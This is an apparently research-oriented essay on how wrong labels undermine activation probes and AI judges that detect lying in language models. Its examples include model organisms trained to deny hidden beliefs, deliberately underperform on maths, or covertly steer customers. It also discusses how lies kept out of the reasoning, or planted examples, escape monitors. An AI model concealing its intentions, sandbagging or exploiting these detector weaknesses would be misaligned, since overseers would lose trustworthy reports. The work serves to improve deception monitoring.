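*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) builds this asymmetry into its labelling rules. An AI judge reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, and labels a response deceptive if there is enough evidence of an attempt to mislead, and non-deceptive otherwise. The judge agreed well with human annotators on deceptive responses, with an F1 score of 0.916 (F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are deceptive with the share of deceptive responses that are flagged, and 1 is perfect). But the annotators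 couldn't see unwritten intentions either, so this agreement doesn't measure how many silent lies the judge misses.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 responses are deceptive and that the reasoning reveals the deception in 240 of them. The labeller marks those 240 as deceptive and the other 760 as honest. None of the deceptive labels is wrong, so a is zero, but 60 of the 760 honest labels are wrong, so b is 8%. Although b is small, the 60 missed lies are all ones that the reasoning doesn't reveal. By the earlier formula for missed lies, the probe then turns away from whatever distinguishes these lies from the ones that the reasoning reveals.

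A judge can also label an honest response deceptive, for example when a model writes about deceiving someone as part of a story, or considers a lie and rejects it. Asad and colleagues tell their judge not to count rejected plans as deception. With a cautious rule like theirs, most errors should still be deceptive responses labeled honest.

One could instead discard every response whose reasoning is unclear. This avoids the wrong labels, but it leaves a training set without lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal. As Smith and colleagues point out, a detector that merely recognises language about deception would also score very well on a test set built this way. Such a test can't show whether the detector would catch a model that keeps its plans out of its reasoning.

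### Model organisms that may not believe what they deny

Researchers often train a model to have a secret and deny it, and label each denial a lie. The label is right only if the model believes the secret while denying it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence of such beliefs in most of them. For three families, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One of these developers wrote that its models, trained to underperform on tests, probably didn't think of themselves as underperforming on purpose.

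Asad and colleagues provide more direct evidence that deception labels can be wrong. They tested models from Liars' Bench that answer reading questions falsely whenever the prompt contains a trigger, such as a female name. They asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct. Ordinary models that lied on instruction gave their false answers average scores of 0.05 to 0.12, while two of the triggered models gave theirs 0.84 and 0.87. Self-reports don't prove what a model believes, but these two behave as if training had changed the answer they consider true. Almost all labels that call these two models' false answers lies may therefore be wrong.

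Self-reports can also be wrong because a model confesses to hidden behaviour it was never trained to have. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, the base of many model organisms, about four such behaviours. It confessed to each on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

To get better labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms, with seven kinds of hidden behaviour, from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One kind is trained to believe that the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender. Another is trained to make deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English. The researchers kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also tested some organisms on unfamiliar tasks where the belief matters indirectly, such as translating into French when the verb ending depends on the speaker's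 gender. The gender organisms applied the trained belief in 60% of cases on one base model and 78% on the other. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

Detectors did much worse on these organisms than on lies that researchers had prompted models to tell. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so random guessing scores 0.5.

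| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe trained on instructed true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier of answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

An AI judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The researchers had selected the lies using the same kind of evidence, which gave the judge an advantage.

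Wrong labels could explain part of the fall, but so could the change of setting, because the probes were trained on lies about facts and tested on the organisms' lies about themselves. To separate the causes, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the instructions they had used to create the gender organisms. The first probe in the table also failed there, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so the change of setting is enough to explain its failure. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, so the training contributed to its lower score on the trained versions. The training may have changed how the model represents a lie, or it may have left the model without the belief.

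Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested larger probes, trained on much more varied data, on the institute's seven kinds of organism and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, which suggests that better detectors can recover much of the loss. It also limits how wrong those labels can be. If test labels are wrong at random within each class, a perfect detector has a measured AUROC of

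$$1-\frac{a+b}{2}.$$

An AUROC of 0.904 would then mean that a + b is at most 19%. This limit assumes that the probe detects belief. It might instead detect that a question concerns the topic the organism was trained on, which would separate the two groups even if the organism believed nothing.

The probes did worst on a maths organism, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this organism doesn't necessarily believe it has a hidden goal when asked about one. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once they put an example of its deliberate mistakes into the conversation. Their explanation is consistent with the 94% that Cooney and colleagues measured, because a model can act on a goal while doing maths and have no access to it in an interview. But a probe's failure is weak evidence that the labels are wrong, since anyone could use the same argument to excuse a bad probe. The researchers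 also cross-checked with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

Their own model organism shows how much a label can depend on context. The model steers paying business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. The probe detected its denials to business customers almost perfectly, but flagged only 2% of the same denials when a free user asked. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free users, and that this persona may not believe it has the goal of promoting the provider. If so, whether the denial is a lie depends on whether beliefs belong to the whole model or to the persona it is using.

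### Which contamination models fit

Few of these errors resemble the independent label flips that the simplest theorems assume. The table matches each error with the closest standard model.

| Source of error | Closest model | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators split on borderline responses | Massart noise | The chance of an error varies by response and may stay below one half |
| Wrong or ambiguous answer keys | Class-dependent flips if unrelated to the activations, otherwise a patterned error | The same question produces the same mistake each time |
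| AI judges applying a bad rule | Nasty noise | The judge mislabels one kind of response almost every time, which breaks the Massart condition |
| Silent deception labelled honest | Nasty noise, with b above zero and a near zero | The errors all affect one kind of lie |
| Organisms without the supposed belief | Huber contamination of the deceptive class | A whole group of examples comes from a different distribution |
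| Filters that discard disputed examples | The removal part of nasty noise | Hard but correct examples disappear |
| Role-play and prompts that change beliefs | None until someone fixes a definition | There is no correct label to compare with |

Nasty noise covers every row except the last, but that generality weakens the guarantees. In the earlier example with class averages three standard deviations apart, the explicit guarantee for the filtered probe held only up to about 19% contamination in each class. If the 34% for Liars' Bench were the true error rate among its lies, it would be well above that limit. The 8% to 10% disagreement between human annotators would be below it, but the guarantee would also require far more examples than most deception datasets contain.

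None of these audits reports an example that someone planted to mislead a probe. The closest cases are the triggered models in Liars' Bench, which researchers built openly as test subjects. But the audits check whether a label fits its transcript or whether an answer key is right, and weren't designed to find planted examples. A planted example can pass both checks if its label is correct and only its activation is unusual.

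## Setting and testing an alarm threshold with contaminated data

A probe with exactly the right direction can still make a poor alarm if its threshold is badly chosen. Researchers also need labelled data to choose the threshold and measure the probe's performance, and these labels can be as wrong as those in the training set.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Suppose the probe is already trained and the errors in the test labels are random within each class. AUROC compares a random example labelled deceptive with a random one labelled honest. Either label can be wrong, so there are four kinds of pair. Let A be the true AUROC.

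| Truth about the example labelled deceptive | Truth about the example labelled honest | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Honest | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Deceptive | Deceptive | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| Honest | Honest | a(1 − b) | ½ |
| Honest | Deceptive | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying each share by its chance and adding up gives

$$A_{\text{measured}}-\tfrac12=(1-a-b)\left(A-\tfrac12\right).$$

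Menon and colleagues proved this by averaging over thresholds. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) breaks down the measured value by the same kinds of pair.

An AI reviewer disputed the answer keys in Liars' Bench at rates of 0.34 and 0.13. With these values for a and b, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 would have a measured AUROC of 0.5 + 0.53 × 0.45, or about 0.74. Someone who didn't know about the wrong labels would conclude that this very good probe was mediocre. Even a perfect probe would only reach 0.765.

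The better of two probes still scores higher on average, but the gap between them is multiplied by the same factor of 0.53. A researcher who has estimated a and b can reverse the formula, but doing so nearly doubles the chance error. Balanced accuracy's distance from one half is also multiplied by this factor. Menon and colleagues proved that no other weighting of the false-positive and miss rates has such a simple relationship to its true value.

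### Errors that training and test labels share

Random errors in the test labels can only lower the expected score of a probe that is better than chance, but systematic errors can raise it if the training labels contain the same errors.

The judge in the earlier example labels every polite lie honest. Training on its labels rotated the probe 45°, so a polite lie and a blunt honest answer got the same score. The table compares this probe with one that points in the correct direction, counting ties as half.

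| Probe | AUROC by the judge's labels | AUROC by the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the judge's labels | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Correct direction | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The worse probe looks perfect when tested against the judge's labels. The correct probe appears to make errors because it gives high scores to polite lies, which the judge labels as honest. More test data from the same judge would only increase confidence in this wrong ranking.

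This problem could affect real evaluations. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small recurrent network, on a model's activations to detect both requests for cyberattacks and help with them. An AI judge labelled the training and test data. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful test passages, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%.

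Some of the probe's advantage may come from learning patterns specific to the judge's labels. On a separate collection of single requests, which the judge had not labelled, three language models did better than the probe at low false-positive rates. But the probe was trained on long conversations, so the change of material could also explain the reversal. The main test also excluded many of the hardest cases, because the judge left passages unlabelled when its answers conflicted.

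### Hidden lies in the calibration data

The usual way to set a threshold is to score a set of honest conversations and choose the value that 1% of them exceed. Suppose 10,000 conversations are labelled "honest", but 200 of them contain lies that the labeller missed, and the probe ranks these 200 above all the others.

The threshold then goes just below the 100th-highest score, which is the median score of the 200 lies. If other lies score similarly, the alarm catches about 50% of them. Its true false-positive rate is zero, because all 100 conversations above the threshold are deceptive. With correct labels, the threshold would fall among the honest conversations, and the alarm would catch 100% of the lies.

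AUROC would barely reflect this. If the deceptive test labels are all correct, the formula gives a measured AUROC of 0.99, even though the wrong labels have halved recall.

In general, let F be the true false-positive rate and R the recall, and suppose the missed lies are typical ones. The share of supposedly honest conversations that the probe flags is

$$F_{\text{measured}}=(1-b)F+bR .$$

If researchers fix the left side at 1%, every missed lie that the probe flags reduces the number of false alarms allowed. The next table shows this for the earlier example of two normal classes with means three standard deviations apart.

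| Lies among the "honest" calibration data (b) | True false-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 75% |
| 0.5% | 0.65% | 70% |
| 1% | 0.38% | 63% |
| 2% | 0.09% | 45% |
| 5% | 0.006% | 20% |

Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, derive a correction from data with wrong labels on both sides. In the notation used here, the gap between the measured and true false-positive rates is

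$$F_{\text{measured}}-F=\frac{b}{1-a-b}\left(R_{\text{measured}}-F_{\text{measured}}\right),$$

where the measured recall is the share of examples labelled deceptive that the probe flags. In the example with 200 hidden lies, the gap is 0.02/0.98 × 0.49, or 1%, so the formula correctly shows that there are no false alarms. A researcher could then lower the threshold until the corrected rate reached 1%.

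The correction is sensitive to b, however. In this example, setting b to 1% instead of 2% would give a false-positive rate of 0.5% instead of zero. Yao and colleagues found that even error-rate estimates that are right on average don't keep false positives below the target reliably enough, because overestimating the noise lowers the threshold too far. They recommend deliberately underestimating the error rates.

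*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured the same effect on images. Its detectors flag an image if its score ranks in the top 1% of a reference set of supposedly ordinary images. When 1%, 3% and 5% of the reference set were outliers, the actual false-positive rates averaged 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.4% over six datasets. With a clean reference set, the detectors would have caught 1.17, 1.55 and 1.96 times as many outliers.

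The false positive rate F can also exceed the 1% target, but only if the hidden lies score so low that the probe catches fewer than 1% of them. Even if it catches none, F rises only to 1%/(1 − b), or 1.05% when b is 5%. Lies in the calibration data can therefore ruin recall but can hardly increase the false positive rate.

Removing honest examples is more dangerous in this respect. If someone deletes the 100 highest-scoring conversations from 10,000 honest ones, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate will actually flag about 2% of honest conversations. A filter that discards disputed transcripts could do this by accident, since honest conversations that look deceptive are likely to be both disputed and high-scoring. When Bashari and colleagues deleted the top 5% of scores without checking them, in data with 5% contamination, the false-positive rate rose to 3.6%.

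Checking the labels of suspicious images before deleting any worked much better. Bashari and colleagues checked the true labels of the 50 highest-scoring reference images and removed only the real outliers. This restored all of the lost detections at 1% contamination and most of them at 5%, while keeping false positives at or below 1%. Checking 50 random images and using only the clean ones as the reference set detected nothing, because a new score can at best rank first among 51, which is about the top 2%, and detection required the top 1%.

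In the example with 200 hidden lies, checking the 100 highest-scoring conversations and removing the lies would raise recall from 50% to over 99%. But this depends on the checker recognising lies that the first labeller missed.

### A threshold that was wrong for another reason

Threshold errors can be large even when every label is right. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment, they could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the published method and the released code.

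The described method averaged the token scores within each response and set the threshold so that 1% of the calibration responses exceeded it. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the responses and used the 99th percentile of their individual scores, which was a calibration discrepancy rather than label contamination. With the calibration corrected, recall on the role-playing test set was 73.2%.

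The direction of the change is a little surprising, because individual tokens usually vary more than averages, which would normally make the pooled threshold higher and catch fewer lies. Cooney and colleagues don't explain this, but they note that the original researchers had already found thresholds very unstable. One possible cause is differences in response length. Suppose 980 calibration responses have 200 tokens each, and another 20 have five tokens each and unusually high scores. The short responses supply only 0.05% of the tokens, so they hardly affect the pooled percentile, but they make up 2% of the responses, so the correct threshold falls among their scores.

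### Average error and the extreme tail

Recall at 1% false positives depends on the highest-scoring 1% of honest responses, while AUROC averages over all of them. If the probe misses a share 1 − R of the lies at a false-positive rate F, each missed lie scores below at least a share F of the honest responses. At least F(1 − R) of all pairs are therefore in the wrong order, so

$$R\ge 1-\frac{1-A}{F}.$$

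At a 1% false positive rate, an AUROC of 0.999 guarantees a recall of at least 90%, but with an AUROC of 0.99 the recall can be zero. For example, if 1% of honest responses are fiction that scores above every lie, an alarm set to flag 1% of honest responses can flag all of the fiction and none of the lies.

The theorems about dividing boundaries have the same weakness. They bound the overall error, and if lies are rare, that error can be tiny even for a probe that misses every lie.

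Robust averages limit how far contamination can tilt the probe, but the effect of a given tilt depends on the tails of the honest scores. The realistic guarantee for these averages assumes only bounded variance. Under that assumption alone, ensuring at most 1% false positives requires a threshold about 10 standard deviations above the honest average, where few probes would catch many lies. For normally distributed scores, 2.3 standard deviations is enough.

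Researchers can avoid assumptions about the tails by counting false alarms on honest data, but they need many examples. By the formula Yao and colleagues use, it takes at least 299 independent honest examples to be 95% sure that the false positive rate is below 1%, and with only 299, the threshold must be set at the highest score among them. For a target of 0.1%, it takes at least 2,995.

The detector with the best average performance can be worse than another at low false-positive rates, as Alfano and colleagues found on single requests. Their probe had the highest AUROC of the six detectors, 0.962. At a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, its recall was 67.6% and its actual false-positive rate was 2%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model that reads the text, had an AUROC of 0.953 but did best of the six when the comparison covered only false-positive rates below 10%.

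### How production systems choose a threshold

Companies that monitor for misuse face the same problem, and their methods differ in their sensitivity to wrong labels. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates on validation data, instead of fixing a false-positive rate in advance. They give false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5.

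This rule would work well in the example with 200 hidden lies. Without the constant denominator, the weighted error is 50 × 1% + 5 × 50% = 3 if the probe flags half of the lies, and 50 × 2% + 5 × 0 = 1 if it flags all of them, so the rule keeps recall at 100%. With a perfect probe, the rule would fail only if more than 10% of the supposedly honest data were deceptive, because catching lies would then add more to the weighted error than missing them. But the rule needs labelled examples of deception, and it doesn't keep false alarms within a fixed limit.

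Alfano and colleagues set the false-alarm rate per conversation, because one false alarm can interrupt a harmless session. If each message had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of honest 50-message conversations would trigger at least one.

The nominal rate also applies only to data like the calibration set. Alfano and colleagues' 5% setting flagged 5.44% of harmless test conversations but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. Kramár and colleagues found far larger differences with some probes. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts and 82% of very long ones, probably because a long text has more tokens that could score highly. A deception probe calibrated on short everyday answers, such as those in Alpaca, could also raise many false alarms on long transcripts, even if the calibration data contained no lies.

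*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a two-stage system that refuses 0.05% of traffic. A linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive classifier. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because the second classifier checks them. An earlier version used a small language model as the first stage, and the researchers set that model's threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

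A threshold set on positive examples is sensitive to a, the fraction of positives that are mislabelled, instead of b, the fraction of negatives that are mislabelled. Suppose the first stage of a deception monitor must flag 95% of the examples labelled deceptive, but 10% of those are really honest. Even if it flags every real lie, it must also flag half of the mislabelled honest examples to reach 95%. If those examples are typical of honest traffic, half of all honest responses would go to the second stage.

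## What a small set of verified examples adds

Reliable labels for deception are much harder to get than doubtful ones, so a researcher might have thousands of doubtful examples and only a hundred verified ones. A hundred examples are too few to estimate an average accurately in 4,096 dimensions, but the researcher can use them to choose the right average from a few candidates or to estimate how many of the other labels are wrong. Sometimes a handful of verified examples is enough to train a useful probe.

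### When most of a class is wrong

Robust averages fail once half of a class is planted. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) therefore sets an easier goal, called list-decodable learning. Its algorithm returns a short list of candidate averages, at least one of which is close to the true average. In the paper's semi-verified model, the researcher also has a few verified examples and uses them to choose from the list.

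Let α be the share of the class that is correct, and suppose that the correct examples have variance at most σ² in every direction. With at least d/α examples, the algorithm returns on the order of 1/α candidates, and the best of them has an error of at most order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}} .$$

This holds whatever the other examples are. Planted examples that resemble the correct ones can't move the average far, and those that look very different form separate clusters with their own candidates.

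Suppose a dataset has 12,000 examples labelled deceptive, but only 40% are lies and the rest are passages of fiction. The plain average then reflects fiction more than lying, and its error has no guaranteed bound. With d = 4,096, the theorem requires 10,240 examples, so this dataset is large enough if the unknown constants are 1. The list would have two or three candidates, and the best would be within 2.0σ of the true average. If the honest average is exact and ‖Δ‖ = 3σ, the probe's angular error is at most 42°, which is a weak guarantee.

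Choosing from the list takes few verified examples, on the order of log m for m candidates, because comparing two candidates depends only on where the examples fall along the line between them. For example, if σ = 1 and the data are normal, two candidates might be 6 units apart, with the true average on the line between them, 2 units from the correct one. A single verified lie is then closer to the correct candidate 84% of the time, and the average of nine is closer 99.9% of the time. Estimating the average from verified lies alone, with the same error of 2 units, would take about 1,000 of them if the variance is 1 in every direction.

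The verified lies must be typical of all lies. If the researcher could verify only crude lies, those examples might favour a candidate that represents crude lying. The method is unnecessary if the wrong examples are a random sample of honest ones, because the difference of means keeps its direction as long as a + b is below one. The method also doesn't help logistic regression. Charikar and colleagues note that their bound on its loss is of order 1/√α, which is useless because a probe that ignores the activations has a loss of only 0.69.

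A longer list allows a smaller error. In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) proved that for normal data with variance 1 in every direction, an error of ε requires a list of about exp(log²(1/α)/ε²) candidates, regardless of the dimension. With α = 0.4, ε = 0.5 and the constants set to 1, that is 29 candidates, and about 13 verified examples would be enough to choose one. But the algorithm would need several trillion doubtful examples, so the result is only theoretical for now.

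### Measuring contamination with an audit

Verified examples can also reveal how many labels are wrong. Suppose a researcher checks a random 100 of the examples labelled deceptive and finds that 34 are honest. The usual 95% interval for a is

$$0.34\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.34\times0.66}{100}},$$

or about 25% to 43%. Checking 400 labels would halve its width, and an interval of ±3 percentage points would take about 960.

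The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the checker's mistakes. If the checker misses a quarter of the wrong labels and never disputes a correct one, finding 34 errors suggests that a is about 45%. If it catches every wrong label but also disputes 10% of the correct ones, a is only about 27%. Either kind of mistake shifts the estimate by about as much as sampling error does.

Estimating b, the share of honest labels that are wrong, takes more checks because even a small b can do damage. In the earlier threshold-setting example, hidden lies making up 1% of the honest calibration data cut recall from 75% to 63%. A random audit of 100 of those labels would find no lies 37% of the time.

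Many robust estimators require the user to assume a contamination rate. Anderson and Phillips treat this rate as an upper bound on the true one, so the researcher should enter 43% rather than 34%. The guarantee is much weaker at the higher rate. The explicit error bound for the spectral filter is 2.0σ at 25% contamination, 3.3σ at 34% and 7.5σ at 43%. With ‖Δ‖ = 3σ and a perfect honest average, this bound limits the probe's angle only up to about 32% contamination. An audit like this one is therefore a reason to repair the labels before trusting a robust estimator.

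Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, give a method that doesn't require choosing a single rate. The researcher runs the estimator at several assumed rates, each with its own error bound, and picks the lowest rate whose estimate is compatible with the estimate at every higher rate. Two estimates are compatible if the distance between them is no more than the sum of their error bounds. If the true rate is below the breakdown point, the error of the chosen estimate is at most about three times the bound for the true rate.

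The estimates at the true rate and at every higher rate are each within their guaranteed error of the truth, so they are all compatible with one another. The rule therefore never picks a rate above the true one. If it picks a lower rate, the estimate at that rate is still compatible with the estimate at the true rate, which limits how far it can be from the truth.

The method fails if neither the contamination rate nor the spread of the correct examples is known. Suppose nine tenths of the deceptive examples lie close together and one tenth lie far away. The distant tenth could be planted or could be a real but unusual kind of lie, and we can't tell which from the activations alone. A few checks would help more here than a better algorithm, because verifying ten of the distant examples would probably be enough to tell.

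Planted examples may outnumber a small group, which is a problem even for list-decodable methods. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024) combines a list-decodable estimator with an ordinary robust one to find the averages of several well-separated groups when the fraction of outliers is unknown. It is an open question whether different kinds of lie are separated well enough in activation space for this method to work.

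### Training on one to ten positives

A researcher can also train a probe directly on verified examples instead of using them to clean a larger set. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this with spam emails in Gemma 2 9B and with dishonest answers from the MASK benchmark in Llama 3.3 70B. They kept only examples where the model seemed able to identify the right answer, a form of verification that takes little effort. For spam, though, they required only that the model's output lean towards the right answer, so they kept uncertain cases too.

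They compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on the same positives and all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK). The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the results, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a 1% false positive rate.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
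|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The gains are modest, as expected for a difference-of-means probe. With five examples of each class, both averages contribute equally to the sampling error. Unlimited honest examples remove the honest half of the squared error, which reduces the error itself by about 30%. The remaining error comes from having only five deceptive examples. The loss of recall on text messages is a concern for alarms, which usually have to work on material unlike their training data.

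Synthetic copies helped about as much as the extra negatives. Doubling the number of positives with copies written by a language model raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, roughly what doubling the number of real positives achieved. Too many copies did the most harm to probes that compare a response with the two class averages, probably because near-identical copies pull the average towards them. Too many copies would probably also harm difference-of-means probes, which depend on the same averages. Copies also inherit any error in the original label, so one response wrongly labelled a lie can become twenty mislabelled examples.

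How many examples a probe needs depends on how well one kind of example can substitute for another. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations for three concepts: high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Probes for the first two concepts came within a few hundredths of their best AUROC with 80 examples, while the instruction probes needed several hundred.

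Yet for any single kind of conversation, all three concepts needed similar amounts of data. Between 7 and 17 examples of the right kind gave half of the possible improvement. The concepts differed in transfer. A probe trained on one synthetic kind and tested on the others had an AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instructions. If T is this transfer AUROC and K the number of kinds, a mixed dataset needs roughly

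$$R=1+2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many examples as a single kind does. On real data, the formula was right to within a factor of two for 12 of 14 test sets.

For six kinds of lie with a transfer AUROC of 0.8, R would be 3, so about 30 examples would give half of the improvement. If transfer were no better than chance, it would take about 60. Checkervarty didn't test deception, but Hollinsworth and colleagues point to evidence that models may represent different forms of deception along different directions, which would make transfer poor. A researcher who can verify 60 lies should therefore probably verify ten of each of the six kinds. Synthetic examples don't fully replace real ones here either. Real examples of the right kind brought AUROC to at least 0.99, while synthetic ones levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96 even as more were added.

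### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A fixed budget can buy many doubtful labels or a few verified ones. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, studied the best use of data when each example has its own known probability of being corrupt. For normal data with variance 1 in every direction, they achieve a squared error of order

$$\min_t\left(\frac{d}{N(t)}+t^2\right),$$

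where N(t) is the number of examples whose probability of corruption is at most t. The estimator uses those examples and discards the rest.

Suppose activations vary in only 100 directions, and a researcher has 100 verified examples and 10,000 others, each with a 34% chance of being corrupt. If the constants in the error bounds are 1, using all the examples gives a bound of 0.13, while using only the verified ones gives a bound of 1. Discarding the unverified examples would be better only if the researcher had more than about 800 verified ones.

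Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, found a similar pattern when fine-tuning a whole language model, Llama 3 8B, on ordinary yes-or-no questions. They trained it first on cheap labels from a much smaller model and then on good labels, assuming that a cheap label cost $0.10 and a good one $1.

| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
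|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

The cheap labels were useful until there were enough good labels to replace them. The exact budgets are unlikely to apply to probes, which have far fewer parameters to fit. The models are also old, and the experiments gave weak evidence that larger models need fewer examples.

An earlier experiment suggests that verified examples don't have to include the hardest cases. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. For example, the first digit of Bob's answer to an addition problem was one too high. They trained probes for truth only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, whose answers people could most easily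 verify, and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

The best probe trained on easy, verified examples had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes trained on Bob's wrong labels and 0.87 for probes trained on correct labels. It therefore recovered about three quarters of the difference. This is encouraging because the mistakes followed a pattern, and most corrections for label noise fail in that case. But the probes detected whether an answer was true, not whether the model meant to deceive.

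Later work on lying is less encouraging. Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Detection of prompted lies improved as the models became more capable, but activation probes did much worse on the model organisms described earlier. Probes did better on these organisms after Hollinsworth and colleagues trained them on more varied falsehoods.

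### Where to spend a checking budget

The simplest way to choose which labels to check is a random audit. Another is to train a probe on the existing labels and check the examples where its prediction differs from the label.

Confident learning automates this second idea. It splits the data into parts and predicts the class probabilities for each example using a classifier trained on the other parts. For each class, it then averages the predicted probability of that class over the examples with that label. If an example labelled honest has a predicted probability of deception at least as high as the average for examples labelled deceptive, the method treats the label as a likely error. The researcher can then check the example, delete it or change its label.

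Mallen and Belrose tried a fourth option, uncertainty sampling, in which they bought good labels for the examples where the classifier's probability was closest to one half. At a budget of $257 it raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain about the size of the error bars, and at larger budgets it made no difference.

The earlier example of polite and blunt lies shows how much the choice can matter. Of 2,000 responses, half are lies, and half of each class are polite. The probe is an ordinary logistic regression. A researcher can check 100 of the "honest" labels.

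| Labels the researcher checks | Errors found if the judge missed 200 lies at random | Errors found if the judge missed all 500 polite lies |
|---|---|---|
| A random 100 | about 17 | about 33 |
| Those where the probe says "deceptive" | 100 | 0 |
| Those that confident learning flags | 100 | 0 |
| Those where the probe is least certain | 100 | about 50 |

When errors are random, the probe still learns the right direction and disagrees with the wrong labels, so checking disagreements is about six times as efficient as a random audit. When the judge labels every polite lie as honest, the probe learns the judge's rule perfectly and agrees with all 500 wrong labels, so both methods that look for conflict find no errors. Uncertainty sampling does well in this case only because polite lies happen to fall near the probe's decision boundary.

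Random auditing finds fewer errors in the easy case, but it is the only one of these methods that gives an unbiased estimate of a or b. If 80 of 100 suspicious labels are wrong, that is weak evidence about the other labels. It is sensible to start with a random audit of each class, covering every known kind of example, and to spend only the remaining budget on checking disagreements.

Letting confident learning change labels without a human check is riskier. Suppose 50 correctly labelled lies of omission resemble honest answers so closely that the probe gives them low scores. The method would probably relabel them as honest, which would train the next probe to score lies of omission as honest.

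Even a random audit fails if the checker makes the same mistakes as the labeller. A second AI judge that also labels polite lies as honest would confirm all 100 labels, and the researcher would conclude with 95% confidence that b is below 3% when it is 33%. Mallen and colleagues point out that a source of information can help even if it is no more accurate than existing ones, as long as its errors are different. A checker should therefore use other evidence, such as the model's answer to the same question without any pressure to lie, and work from a fixed definition of deception.

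More labellers can help if some of them are reliable. *A Data Prism* studies the semi-verified model when most labellers are bad. If more than one in sixteen labellers is always right, having each labeller judge four random items is enough to recover nearly all the true labels. Good labellers can also make some mistakes, as long as the mistakes are independent. If a group of AI judges all miss polite lies, none of them is a good labeller in this sense, so collecting more labels from them wouldn't reveal the error.
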